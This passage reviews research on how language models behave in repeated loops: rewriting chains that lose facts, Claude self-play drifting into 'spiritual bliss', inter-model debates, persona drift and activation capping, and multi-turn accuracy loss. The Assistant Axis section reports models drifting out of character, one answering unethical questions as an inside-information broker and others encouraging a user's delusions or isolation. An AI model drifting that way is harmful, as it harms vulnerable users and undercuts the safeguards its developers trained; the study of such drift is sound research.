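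On the news stories, Llama lost facts about 4.5 times as fast when the intermediate language was Thai rather than French, and Mistral about 5.4 times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because French is closer to English and models have seen more of it in training. When the software picked one of the two models at random for each translation, the French chains did slightly worse than with either model alone, and the Thai chains did better than with Mistral alone but worse than with Llama alone. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions reduced the losses but did not prevent them.

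### Documents edited many times

Stronger models make fewer mistakes per step, so results from small models may not apply to them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models in April 2026, including the leading ones at the time. Their benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, music notation and programming.

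To score long chains of edits without writing a correct answer for every step, the researchers paired each edit with its reverse. For instance, a model splits an account ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new call with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. The software runs ten rounds with various pairs of edits, 20 calls in all, and compares the result with the original after each round. The comparison uses rules written for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not.

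After 20 calls the average score across all models was about 50 out of 100. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 81, 73 and 72. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors rather than many small ones. Only Python programs held up well, with 17 of the 19 models returning them practically intact. Tools for editing files and running code did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them and 71.5 without, although the tool set-up was basic and a better one might help.

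These figures come from a demanding test in which models made large changes to whole documents and nobody checked the results. Someone who asks for small corrections and reads each version should lose much less. But the test is the best evidence here that losses in rewriting loops also occur with larger models.

The other findings have less support from leading models. Wang and colleagues found paraphrasing cycles in models up to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Gurkan and colleagues used newer models, but mostly smaller and cheaper ones. Perez, Tacheny, Mohamed, Hintze and their colleagues all used models much less capable than the leading ones of 2026. Laban and colleagues tested leading models, but they measured damage and did not look for cycles or convergence on common outputs.

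### What the first step predicts

The toy model that alternates between A and B is a fixed function, so cycles and convergence are not evidence against the mathematical claim that a model is a fixed function. The results are relevant to the engineering claim, especially to how well a tester can predict a long chain of rewrites from its first step.

The scores from Laban and colleagues allow a direct check. They conclude that short tests are not enough, and they point to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. After the first pair of edits the two models were almost level, but after ten pairs they were 16 points apart. If every pair of edits preserved the same share of the document, a model's final score would be its first score multiplied by itself ten times. The table compares this prediction with the measured result:

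| Model | Score after one pair | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

All five models did less damage than simple compounding predicts. One possible reason is that the most fragile details disappear first and the rest are easier to preserve. Another is that the software often had to reuse the same edits, and the researchers found that repeating one edit does less damage than varying them. Either way, the rate of loss changes along the chain, and we can't tell by how much from the first step alone.

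A model's score after one pair of edits separates strong models from weak ones very well. Ranking all 19 models by their scores after one pair and again after ten gives two rankings with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. The early score is much worse at separating models of similar quality. Six models scored between 90.8 and 92.7 after the first pair, but their scores after ten pairs ranged from 48 to 66.

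A tester may not need to run the whole chain. Perez and colleagues re-estimated their attractors from only the first 10 rounds and found, by visual comparison, that the estimates closely matched the texts after 50 rounds. For gradual changes like these, a short run can replace a long one. It would be less reliable for the lorry story, which was still mostly accurate after two rounds, but in which a fine became compensation somewhere between rounds 10 and 50.

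## What happens when models talk only to each other

In a rewriting loop, the software gives the model a task by sending an instruction such as "paraphrase this" with every call. Researchers can remove the task by letting a model converse freely with a copy of itself, which is known as self-play. The software keeps a separate history of the conversation for each copy, in which that copy's own messages are labelled "assistant" and the other's "user", and calls the same model with each history in turn. No person adds anything after the opening instruction.

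### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic published the best-known self-play result in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's report on how it tested the model. Two copies of the model talked to each other after vague opening instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

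Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, on average 96 times, or about three times per turn. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but this average is misleading because a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total, and five conversations in six contained none.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they chose, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. That phase therefore seems to depend on software that keeps requesting another message after the conversation has reached a natural end. Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers, describe the same sequence in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman says that models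 left to discuss a subject reach a stopping point, become grateful for the discussion and then drift into bliss.

The pattern also appeared when researchers weren't looking for it. Anthropic ran automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended in Buddhist verse. Bowman had also written prompts to produce the apocalyptic prophecies that people had posted from other conversations between copies of Claude, but he got almost none, and the bliss pattern kept appearing instead.

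Anthropic has good reason to use the word "attractor", since the conversations reached similar states from many starting points. A stricter test would also disturb conversations already in the spiritual state, for example by inserting a question about tax law, and check whether they returned to it. Anthropic does not report such a test.

### The same test on later versions

Anthropic compared several versions of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Each model held 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, starting from different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The results varied widely between models:

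| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Opus 4 | consciousness (about 35%) | – |
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | exchanges of emoji (about 65%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | single emoji (66%) |
| Opus 4.6 | the performative side of the exchange (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
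| Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The two values marked "about" come from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary with values read from the card's bar charts. The others are in Anthropic's text.

Anthropic counted different things to get the 35% for Opus 4 and the 90 to 100% from a year earlier. The older figure covers every conversation that touched on consciousness or related questions, while the newer one covers only conversations in which consciousness was the main topic. If two copies spent eight turns on consciousness, twelve on thanking each other and ten on emoji, their conversation would count towards the older figure but probably not the newer one. The older description was also broader, since it included the models' "own existence and experience", whereas the newer classification has a separate category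 for uncertainty. The opening instructions differed too. The figures therefore don't show that Opus 4 changed or that either count was wrong.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. Anthropic reports that consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview conversations most often open with remarks about the model's own experience, and one printed example includes the question "What's your experience like right now?" Under the broad 2025 description, such a conversation would have counted as being about consciousness. Part of the fall from 72% to under 5% may therefore come from how Anthropic sorted the topics.

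The bliss pattern ended 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, and was 37 for Mythos Preview. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer any more symbols and the other accepted this as the last word, but they went on exchanging emoji and farewells because the software kept requesting messages until turn 30.

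Anthropic describes these differences as distinct "personalities", though it is unsure whether they amount to more than trained habits of style. It also finds that, across versions, some conversations open with a small task the copies invent for themselves, but this structure fades within a few turns, and the copies then either try to end the conversation or repeat themselves.

The public comparison does not cover the next generation of models. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no self-play test in its table of contents.

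### Debates within and between models

All of these figures come from one company testing its own models. Ko and Geiping compared models from several companies in a 2026 preprint, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate each of 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one model in favour and the other against. Seven models debated both copies of themselves and other models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only copies of itself, for 10 turns, because of the cost.

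The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that differences between models would stand out. They took the last reply as a debate's endpoint. The debates began in a shared region of the embedding space, and those of different models then moved apart. To measure how distinct a model's endpoints were, Ko and Geiping defined a basin separation score. For model A it is

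S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

where W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. B is whichever other model makes this distance smallest. The scores, along with two other measures from the study, were these:

| Model | Separation score | Spread at last turn ÷ spread at first | Pull towards partner |
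|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest rival. This is a mistake, because the score can never be below 1. Suppose A's endpoints lie at −1 and 1 on a line, so that W(A) is 1. If B's endpoints lie at the same two places, the squared distances between the sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so two identical sets score 2. If all of B's endpoints lie at 0, the centre of A's, the score is 1, the minimum. In general, the score is 1 + d/W(A), where d is the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre. Four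 of the eight models score below 2, which happens when the rival's endpoints are more tightly bunched and lie close to the centre of the model's own.

The silhouette score, another of their measures, suits the question better. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for clearly separate groups and values near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, a weak separation but one very unlikely to be chance. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, but this score would have been low anyway because the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages.

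Most models' debates on different topics did not converge either. For five of the eight models, the spread across topics grew between the first turn and the last, and it grew most for Claude Opus 4.5. In the study, "attractor" therefore means a broad region typical of a model, not a state that pulls conversations together, as the spiritual phase of Opus 4 seemed to do.

Two checks support the more modest claim that the model matters. When the researchers replaced the opposing roles with two neutral "discussants", each model's debates still separated from those of other models, so the assigned conflict did not cause the separation. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions. They judged both results from plots, and three runs per debate are too few to estimate well how much debates vary by chance alone.

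### Unequal influence

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the final replies from debates each model held with itself. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to about −1% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness has little to do with the models influencing each other, because replies from the same conversation are more likely to address the same points than replies from separate conversations.

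Ko and Geiping then measured which model had moved more. Let s(A) and s(B) be the models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and let m be A's endpoint in the debate with B. A's pull towards its partner is

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The value is 0 if A ends at its own self-play endpoint and 1 if it ends at B's. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists influence and that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced, but GPT-4.1 nano debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini, which is from the same company.

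Values around 0.5 can also arise without any influence. If the three endpoints were random points scattered around a common centre in a space with hundreds of dimensions, they would all be about equally far apart. The point closest to m on the line between s(A) and s(B) would then be the midpoint, so α would be about 0.5, and m's distance from the line would be about 0.87 times the line's length. Grok 4.1's measured values are 0.52 and 0.89. Replacing m with a second self-play run of each model would show how much "pull" chance alone produces.

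The evidence for Haiku's influence is stronger. In its debates with Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Nemotron, the partner was pulled about 0.5 more than Haiku was. Chance tends to raise the apparent pull on the model whose endpoints vary more. Haiku's endpoints vary more across topics than those of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, so chance would tend to shrink the gap in its debates with those two models. Against Qwen 3.5, Haiku had no clear advantage.

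The influence is easier to see in the models' messages, which another model classified by type of argument. In self-play, about a third of Haiku's output was commentary on the conversation. When other models talked with Haiku, the share of such commentary in their output was 15 percentage points higher than in their own self-play. No other model raised its partners' share by more than 4 points. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Haiku asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to comment on the discussion too.

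A developer who combines two models therefore can't predict the result just by averaging their separate behaviour.

### Amplification of a slight bias

Scott Alexander offers the most widely discussed explanation of the Claude pattern in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He supposes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss. The tendency is too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when Claude talks to itself, each reply adds to it. He compares this to ChatGPT repeatedly copying an image until the people in it turned into caricatures of black people, which he attributes to a slight bias towards showing diversity.

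If this explanation is right, conversations should drift gradually towards a model's existing leanings, and outside material should limit this drift. Bowman's experience fits, since prompts that steer a conversation elsewhere can prevent the bliss state. The change across versions also fits, because models with different leanings should end their conversations differently. But the explanation is hard to refute if any ending can be attributed to the model's leanings afterwards. To test it, someone would have to measure a new model's leanings in single replies and use them to predict how its self-play will end before running it.

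Under these instructions, Opus 4 had more than a slight tendency to bring up consciousness. In the example Anthropic prints, its first message contains a question about what kind of consciousness the other AI has. A tester could discover this tendency with single calls, but the loop is needed to explain the later move to gratitude, mantras and silence.

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected that if each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become ever more manic, but it winds down into silence. Fish agreed that simple amplification would probably produce ever deeper philosophy, whereas the conversations pass through distinct phases. He was also surprised that one theme dominated so completely.

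Amplification could still explain the winding down if the models amplify agreement rather than excitement. Two copies that agree about everything soon have little to add, and their messages can shrink to thanks and symbols. Ko and Geiping's debates give this idea some support. The average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, even though the researchers had assigned the models opposing sides. About half of GPT-4o mini's late messages were social remarks with no argument. When it debated school uniforms with Gemini Flash Lite, the two models ended up thanking and praising each other in nearly identical sentences. Claude models are therefore not the only ones that end up thanking each other, though they may be the only ones that turn to spiritual language.

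The same study also gives evidence against amplification as a general rule. When the researchers assigned no sides, each model's opinion settled at a level typical of that model and did not become steadily more extreme. Conversation can evidently increase agreement without making opinions more extreme, and Alexander's account does not predict which tendencies will grow.

### Falling entropy

Another explanation concerns predictability. The entropy of a model's next token is

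H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of token i. It is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. In the toy model that continues "The dog chased", the entropy at temperature 1 is about 1.2 bits. If "cat" had a probability of 0.98 and the other words 0.01 each, it would be about 0.16. As two copies adopt the same topic and style, each message should make the next more predictable. The expected end is then repetition or silence, whatever the topic.

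This account directly answers Collier's objection and predicts that entropy will fall over the conversation. It doesn't obviously explain why the models should turn to spirituality before they fall silent. One suggestion is that words like "eternal", "perfect" and "always" leave little to add, but nobody has tested this.

Training rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that has learned from fair coin flips should give heads and tails 50% each, even though a string of heads would be easier to predict. Learning to reduce prediction error therefore doesn't imply a tendency towards predictable text, although people sometimes extend the argument to say it does.

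Ko and Geiping found that the variety of words within a reply fell as conversations went on, which fits the account. But successive replies did not become more similar in meaning, and in several cases they became less similar. They also measured the mix of words in the finished text, not the model's uncertainty about the next token. A direct test would record the token probabilities during self-play.

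Nearly all the results fit the claim that conversations without new input become repetitive. Results from later versions of Claude count against the stronger claim that every such conversation naturally ends in silence. Most Mythos Preview conversations remained coherent at turn 30, though they went in circles.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview by sending it only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven turns of confusion, the model began to write long serial stories, often for 50 to 100 turns, and eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or "hi". The messages it received contained no agreement or exaggeration, so a conversation can shrink to symbols without two copies echoing each other's enthusiasm, provided that nothing new comes in.

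### An undefined character and the effects of training

In the essay "The Void", the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the assistant character has no defined core. According to the summary in *Claude Finds God*, companies trained language models to play a helpful AI, a character that began as a kind of science fiction, but did not specify who it was. The model fills in the details with patterns from human writing and from its later training. Without a user or a task, the character has little to talk about except itself.

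If this view is right, self-play should often turn to the nature of the speakers, and a more fully specified character should drift less. The topics in the later versions fit the first prediction quite well. Opus 4.6 discusses whether the exchange is a performance and Mythos Preview discusses its uncertainty about its own experience, so the speakers are still the subject even where "consciousness" is no longer the main label. But an undefined character could take many forms, and the theory does not explain why one version ends in mystical verse and another in a single emoji. It also does not explain why the other companies' assistants, whose characters should be just as undefined, turn to praise or slogans.

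Those differences suggest that training causes the pattern. Bowman suggests that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant, taught Claude to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction. If so, the pattern should change when the training changes, and Anthropic's comparison supports this. Every model had the same number of turns and the same opening instructions, yet the bliss ending disappeared after Opus 4.1. The ending must therefore depend on something that differs between versions, and spiritual language isn't inevitable when two language models talk to each other.

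The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible. Bowman points out that Claude versions differ in the text they learn from, how Anthropic fine-tunes them and how much weight it gives each part of the fine-tuning. Whether the bliss ending disappears may also depend on the setting. In one selected debate from Ko and Geiping, Claude Opus 4.5 still moved from argument to symbolic reflection, although models of its generation no longer showed the bliss ending in Anthropic's test.

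None of these explanations depends on whether Claude experiences anything, which Astral Codex Ten treats as a separate question and leaves open. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyful states, assuming some form of experience was present. The same weights produced both this description and the conversations, so the description is not independent evidence about what caused the conversations.

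Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two models that differ only in how strongly their fine-tuning rewards warmth, then running both in self-play with and without the option to stop. If warmth causes the pattern, the warmer model should express gratitude sooner and more often. If the main cause is having to continue after the conversation is over, both models should become repetitive at about the same point, and the option to stop should prevent most of the repetition.

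## Whether behaviour keeps shifting in long conversations and tasks

A person who chats with a model or gives it a long task adds new material at almost every turn, whereas two copies of a model that talk only to each other receive none. These additions could push the model's behaviour further in one direction, hold it steady or bring it back.

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer at turn 1 and a bad one at turn 30. Three things have changed in between:

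- The context is longer, so the model may make worse use of any one part of it.
- The user has moved on to another subject or tone, which might have led to a bad answer at turn 1 as well.
- The context contains 29 of the model's own replies, and the model may repeat their errors or build on their assumptions.

A plot of quality against turn number cannot separate these three causes. An experiment has to change one and keep the other two the same.

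### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer in the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved from that character during conversations. They used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text.

They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 replies, and a second model discarded the replies that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining replies, so that each role became one list of numbers. They did the same for replies in the model's ordinary character. The axis is the difference between two averages:

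v = average for ordinary replies − average over all roles

To find a reply's position on the axis, one multiplies each number in its average activations by the matching number in v and adds up the products. A high position means the reply resembles the model's ordinary replies. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the models more readily took on another identity, and Qwen often claimed a birthplace or years of work experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose, much like Claude's in the late stages of self-play.

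Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This pattern appeared in all three tested models and with each of the three simulated users.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues used embeddings of user messages to predict the position of the model's next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in character. Models moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their existence felt like, revealed emotional distress or requested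 writing in a particular voice. This would explain why coding conversations are stable, since nearly every message in them asks for a bounded task.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message, not on its earlier position. If so, most of this drift comes from the user's content, and an ordinary request should reverse it. This fits one of their examples, in which Qwen was playing a broker of inside information and answering unethical questions until a series of requests for explanations brought it back to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

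The prediction from embeddings is weaker evidence than it looks. A philosophical message at turn 12 usually differs from one at turn 2, so its embedding also reflects how far the conversation has gone. The embedding could therefore predict the position well even if the accumulated history were the cause. Sending the turn-12 message to the model with an empty history would test whether the message or the history is responsible.

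The researchers also tested a way to limit the movement, which they call activation capping. Let h be the activations at one layer, scale v to length 1, and let m be the lowest position allowed. The software replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − m, 0)

If m is 5 and the position h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position becomes 5. A position of 7 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of general ability did not drop. The researchers picked these settings after comparing many on the same prompts and tests, so the results may be somewhat overstated.

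Only a few case studies support the claim that capping helps in long conversations. The researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, and the models stopped encouraging a user's delusions or isolation. But a real user would probably have written something different after the first changed reply. None of the three models reasoned before answering, and none was among the leading models even when the study appeared.

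### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in a conversation settles at a stable level and that simple reminders can lower it. They compare the tested model with a reference model that reads the same history. If q(i) is the tested model's probability for token i and p(i) is the reference model's, the divergence between them at turn t is

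D(t) = Σ q(i) · ln(q(i)/p(i))

D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is about 0.16 in the toy example of "The dog chased", with q taken at temperature 1 and p at temperature 0.5. The study's reference model is GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal.

Their model of how D changes is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is a systematic push or pull that depends on the current divergence, η is bounded random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, the divergence stays near D*, and regular reminders lower that level.

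Dongre and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the model spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, within a word limit. Each new message conflicted with these instructions, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. In one run shown in the paper, with a limit of 130 words, the smaller Llama model wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, and a reminder at turn 4 brought it back to 125. In the other task, τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the models played customers who had to stick to a goal.

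In both tasks, D went up and down without rising steadily. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer service task lowered the average D by 6 to 12%. They also raised another model's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

To estimate the equilibrium in the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in D:

D(t+1) − D(t) = c + s · D(t)

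They take a negative slope s as evidence of a restoring force, and −c/s as the equilibrium. Moving D(t) to the right-hand side gives D(t+1) = c + (1 + s) · D(t), so 1 + s is the loop gain, the part of a displacement that survives one turn. The published slopes give these values:

| Model | Condition | Slope s | Loop gain 1 + s | Fitted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
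| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Pure noise also gives a slope near −1. Suppose D is 15 plus an independent random amount at each turn. After a high value of 19, the next value is 15 on average, so the expected change is −4. After a low value of 12, the expected change is +3. The fitted line has a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 15, although nothing is pulling D back. The slopes for GPT-4.1 without reminders and for the larger Llama model therefore suggest that little carries over from one turn to the next, and they are not evidence of a restoring force.

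For the smaller Llama model with reminders, a loop gain of −1.44 would mean that every displacement reverses and grows instead of settling. This value is probably imprecise, because eight turns give only seven changes to fit. The table also contradicts the claim that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium, since the larger Llama model's equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference also limits the result. A divergence of 15 or 20 probably reflects how differently the two models write from the start. Because GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the tested model, D would stay constant if a long conversation changed both models in the same way. GPT-4.1 compared with itself should score close to 0, and the value given in the text is less than 0.05, but the fitted equilibrium for GPT-4.1 without reminders is 1.8.

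Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow growth. If D rose by 0.1 per turn, it would gain less than 1 in eight turns and about 10 in a hundred. The typical scatter around the larger Llama model's fitted line was more than 4, which would hide the early part of such a rise. Dongre and colleagues do show that behaviour need not get worse at every turn, even when the user keeps pushing against the original instructions, and that a reminder can help.

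### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A user often explains a task over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects accuracy. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. The split version starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and may mention the melting last. A model given only the rate and the target may answer three hours, and then has to change its answer to five when the user mentions the melting.

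The test covered 15 models and six kinds of task, such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, with ten runs of each instruction. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages. For the 13 models that did all six tasks, the average fell from about 68 to 41 out of 100. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they scored 95% as high as with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

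Laban and Hayashi distinguish lost ability from lost reliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, it may now consistently fail a third of the problems it used to solve, which is a loss of aptitude, or it may solve most problems in some runs and fail them in others, which raises unreliability. The results were closer to the second pattern, with aptitude down by 16% and unreliability up by 112%.

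On pass-or-fail tasks, these measures count almost any partial loss as unreliability. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does one that solves it in three. The result is still useful in practice, because it means that starting again will often work.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to cause the loss, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference to reliability. Context length is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, at least for the tasks with short instructions.

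In another test, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received the same list in an empty chat. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the gap of about 14 points between the repeated list and the empty chat seems to come from the earlier messages, both the user's and the model's.

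Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions, but unreliability stayed at about 32 points when the instructions came in pieces. Small differences in an early reply, including those caused by rounding, can alter every later turn.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They report a method that greatly reduces the loss in performance. The two explanations overlap, since a model that misjudges what the user wants will also make wrong assumptions. Both imply that the models are able to do the tasks.

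### When errors in the history lead to more errors

Unlike the snowball test, an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the model's own replies from the rest of the conversation. Models received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no special knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time.

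Accuracy per turn nevertheless fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's side of the history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 is due to the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors in the model's earlier answers, because the length stays the same.

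Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a correct history. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct history, so greater size largely removed the effect of length. But the larger models' accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake, much as it follows correct examples in a prompt.

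Such errors may level off or keep growing, depending on the loop gain, which is how strongly the chance of a new error rises with the share of earlier answers that are wrong. For example, if that chance is 2% plus half the share of wrong answers, the error rate levels off at 4%. Researchers can measure the gain directly by inserting histories with different shares of errors.

The researchers' software generated the errors in this experiment at random. Real mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as always misreading the same word, and these could lead to more or fewer later errors than random mistakes do.

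Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that training by trial and error may have steered these models toward correct answers rather than plausible continuations. The second is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, and the new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

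Reasoning models did about as poorly as the others in Laban and Hayashi's test. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their scores, and reasoning models' replies were on average a third longer. The difference between the tasks may explain why reasoning didn't help here. A model can recalculate a running total from the list and the user's words. When an instruction arrives in pieces, the model has to decide which requirements came from the user and which it assumed itself, and a longer reply contains more assumptions.

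### Editing the model's side of the conversation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on ordinary tasks, giving instructions in pieces to five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. The two models released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost less, at 0.14 and 0.16, but this was still a good deal. The study limited replies to 1,000 tokens, so it does not show how the models would have done with lengthy reasoning.

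Li and colleagues then replaced all but the last of the model's replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user messages, and had the model generate its last reply again. The average score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss, so on this measure most of the loss remains without the content of the model's earlier replies.

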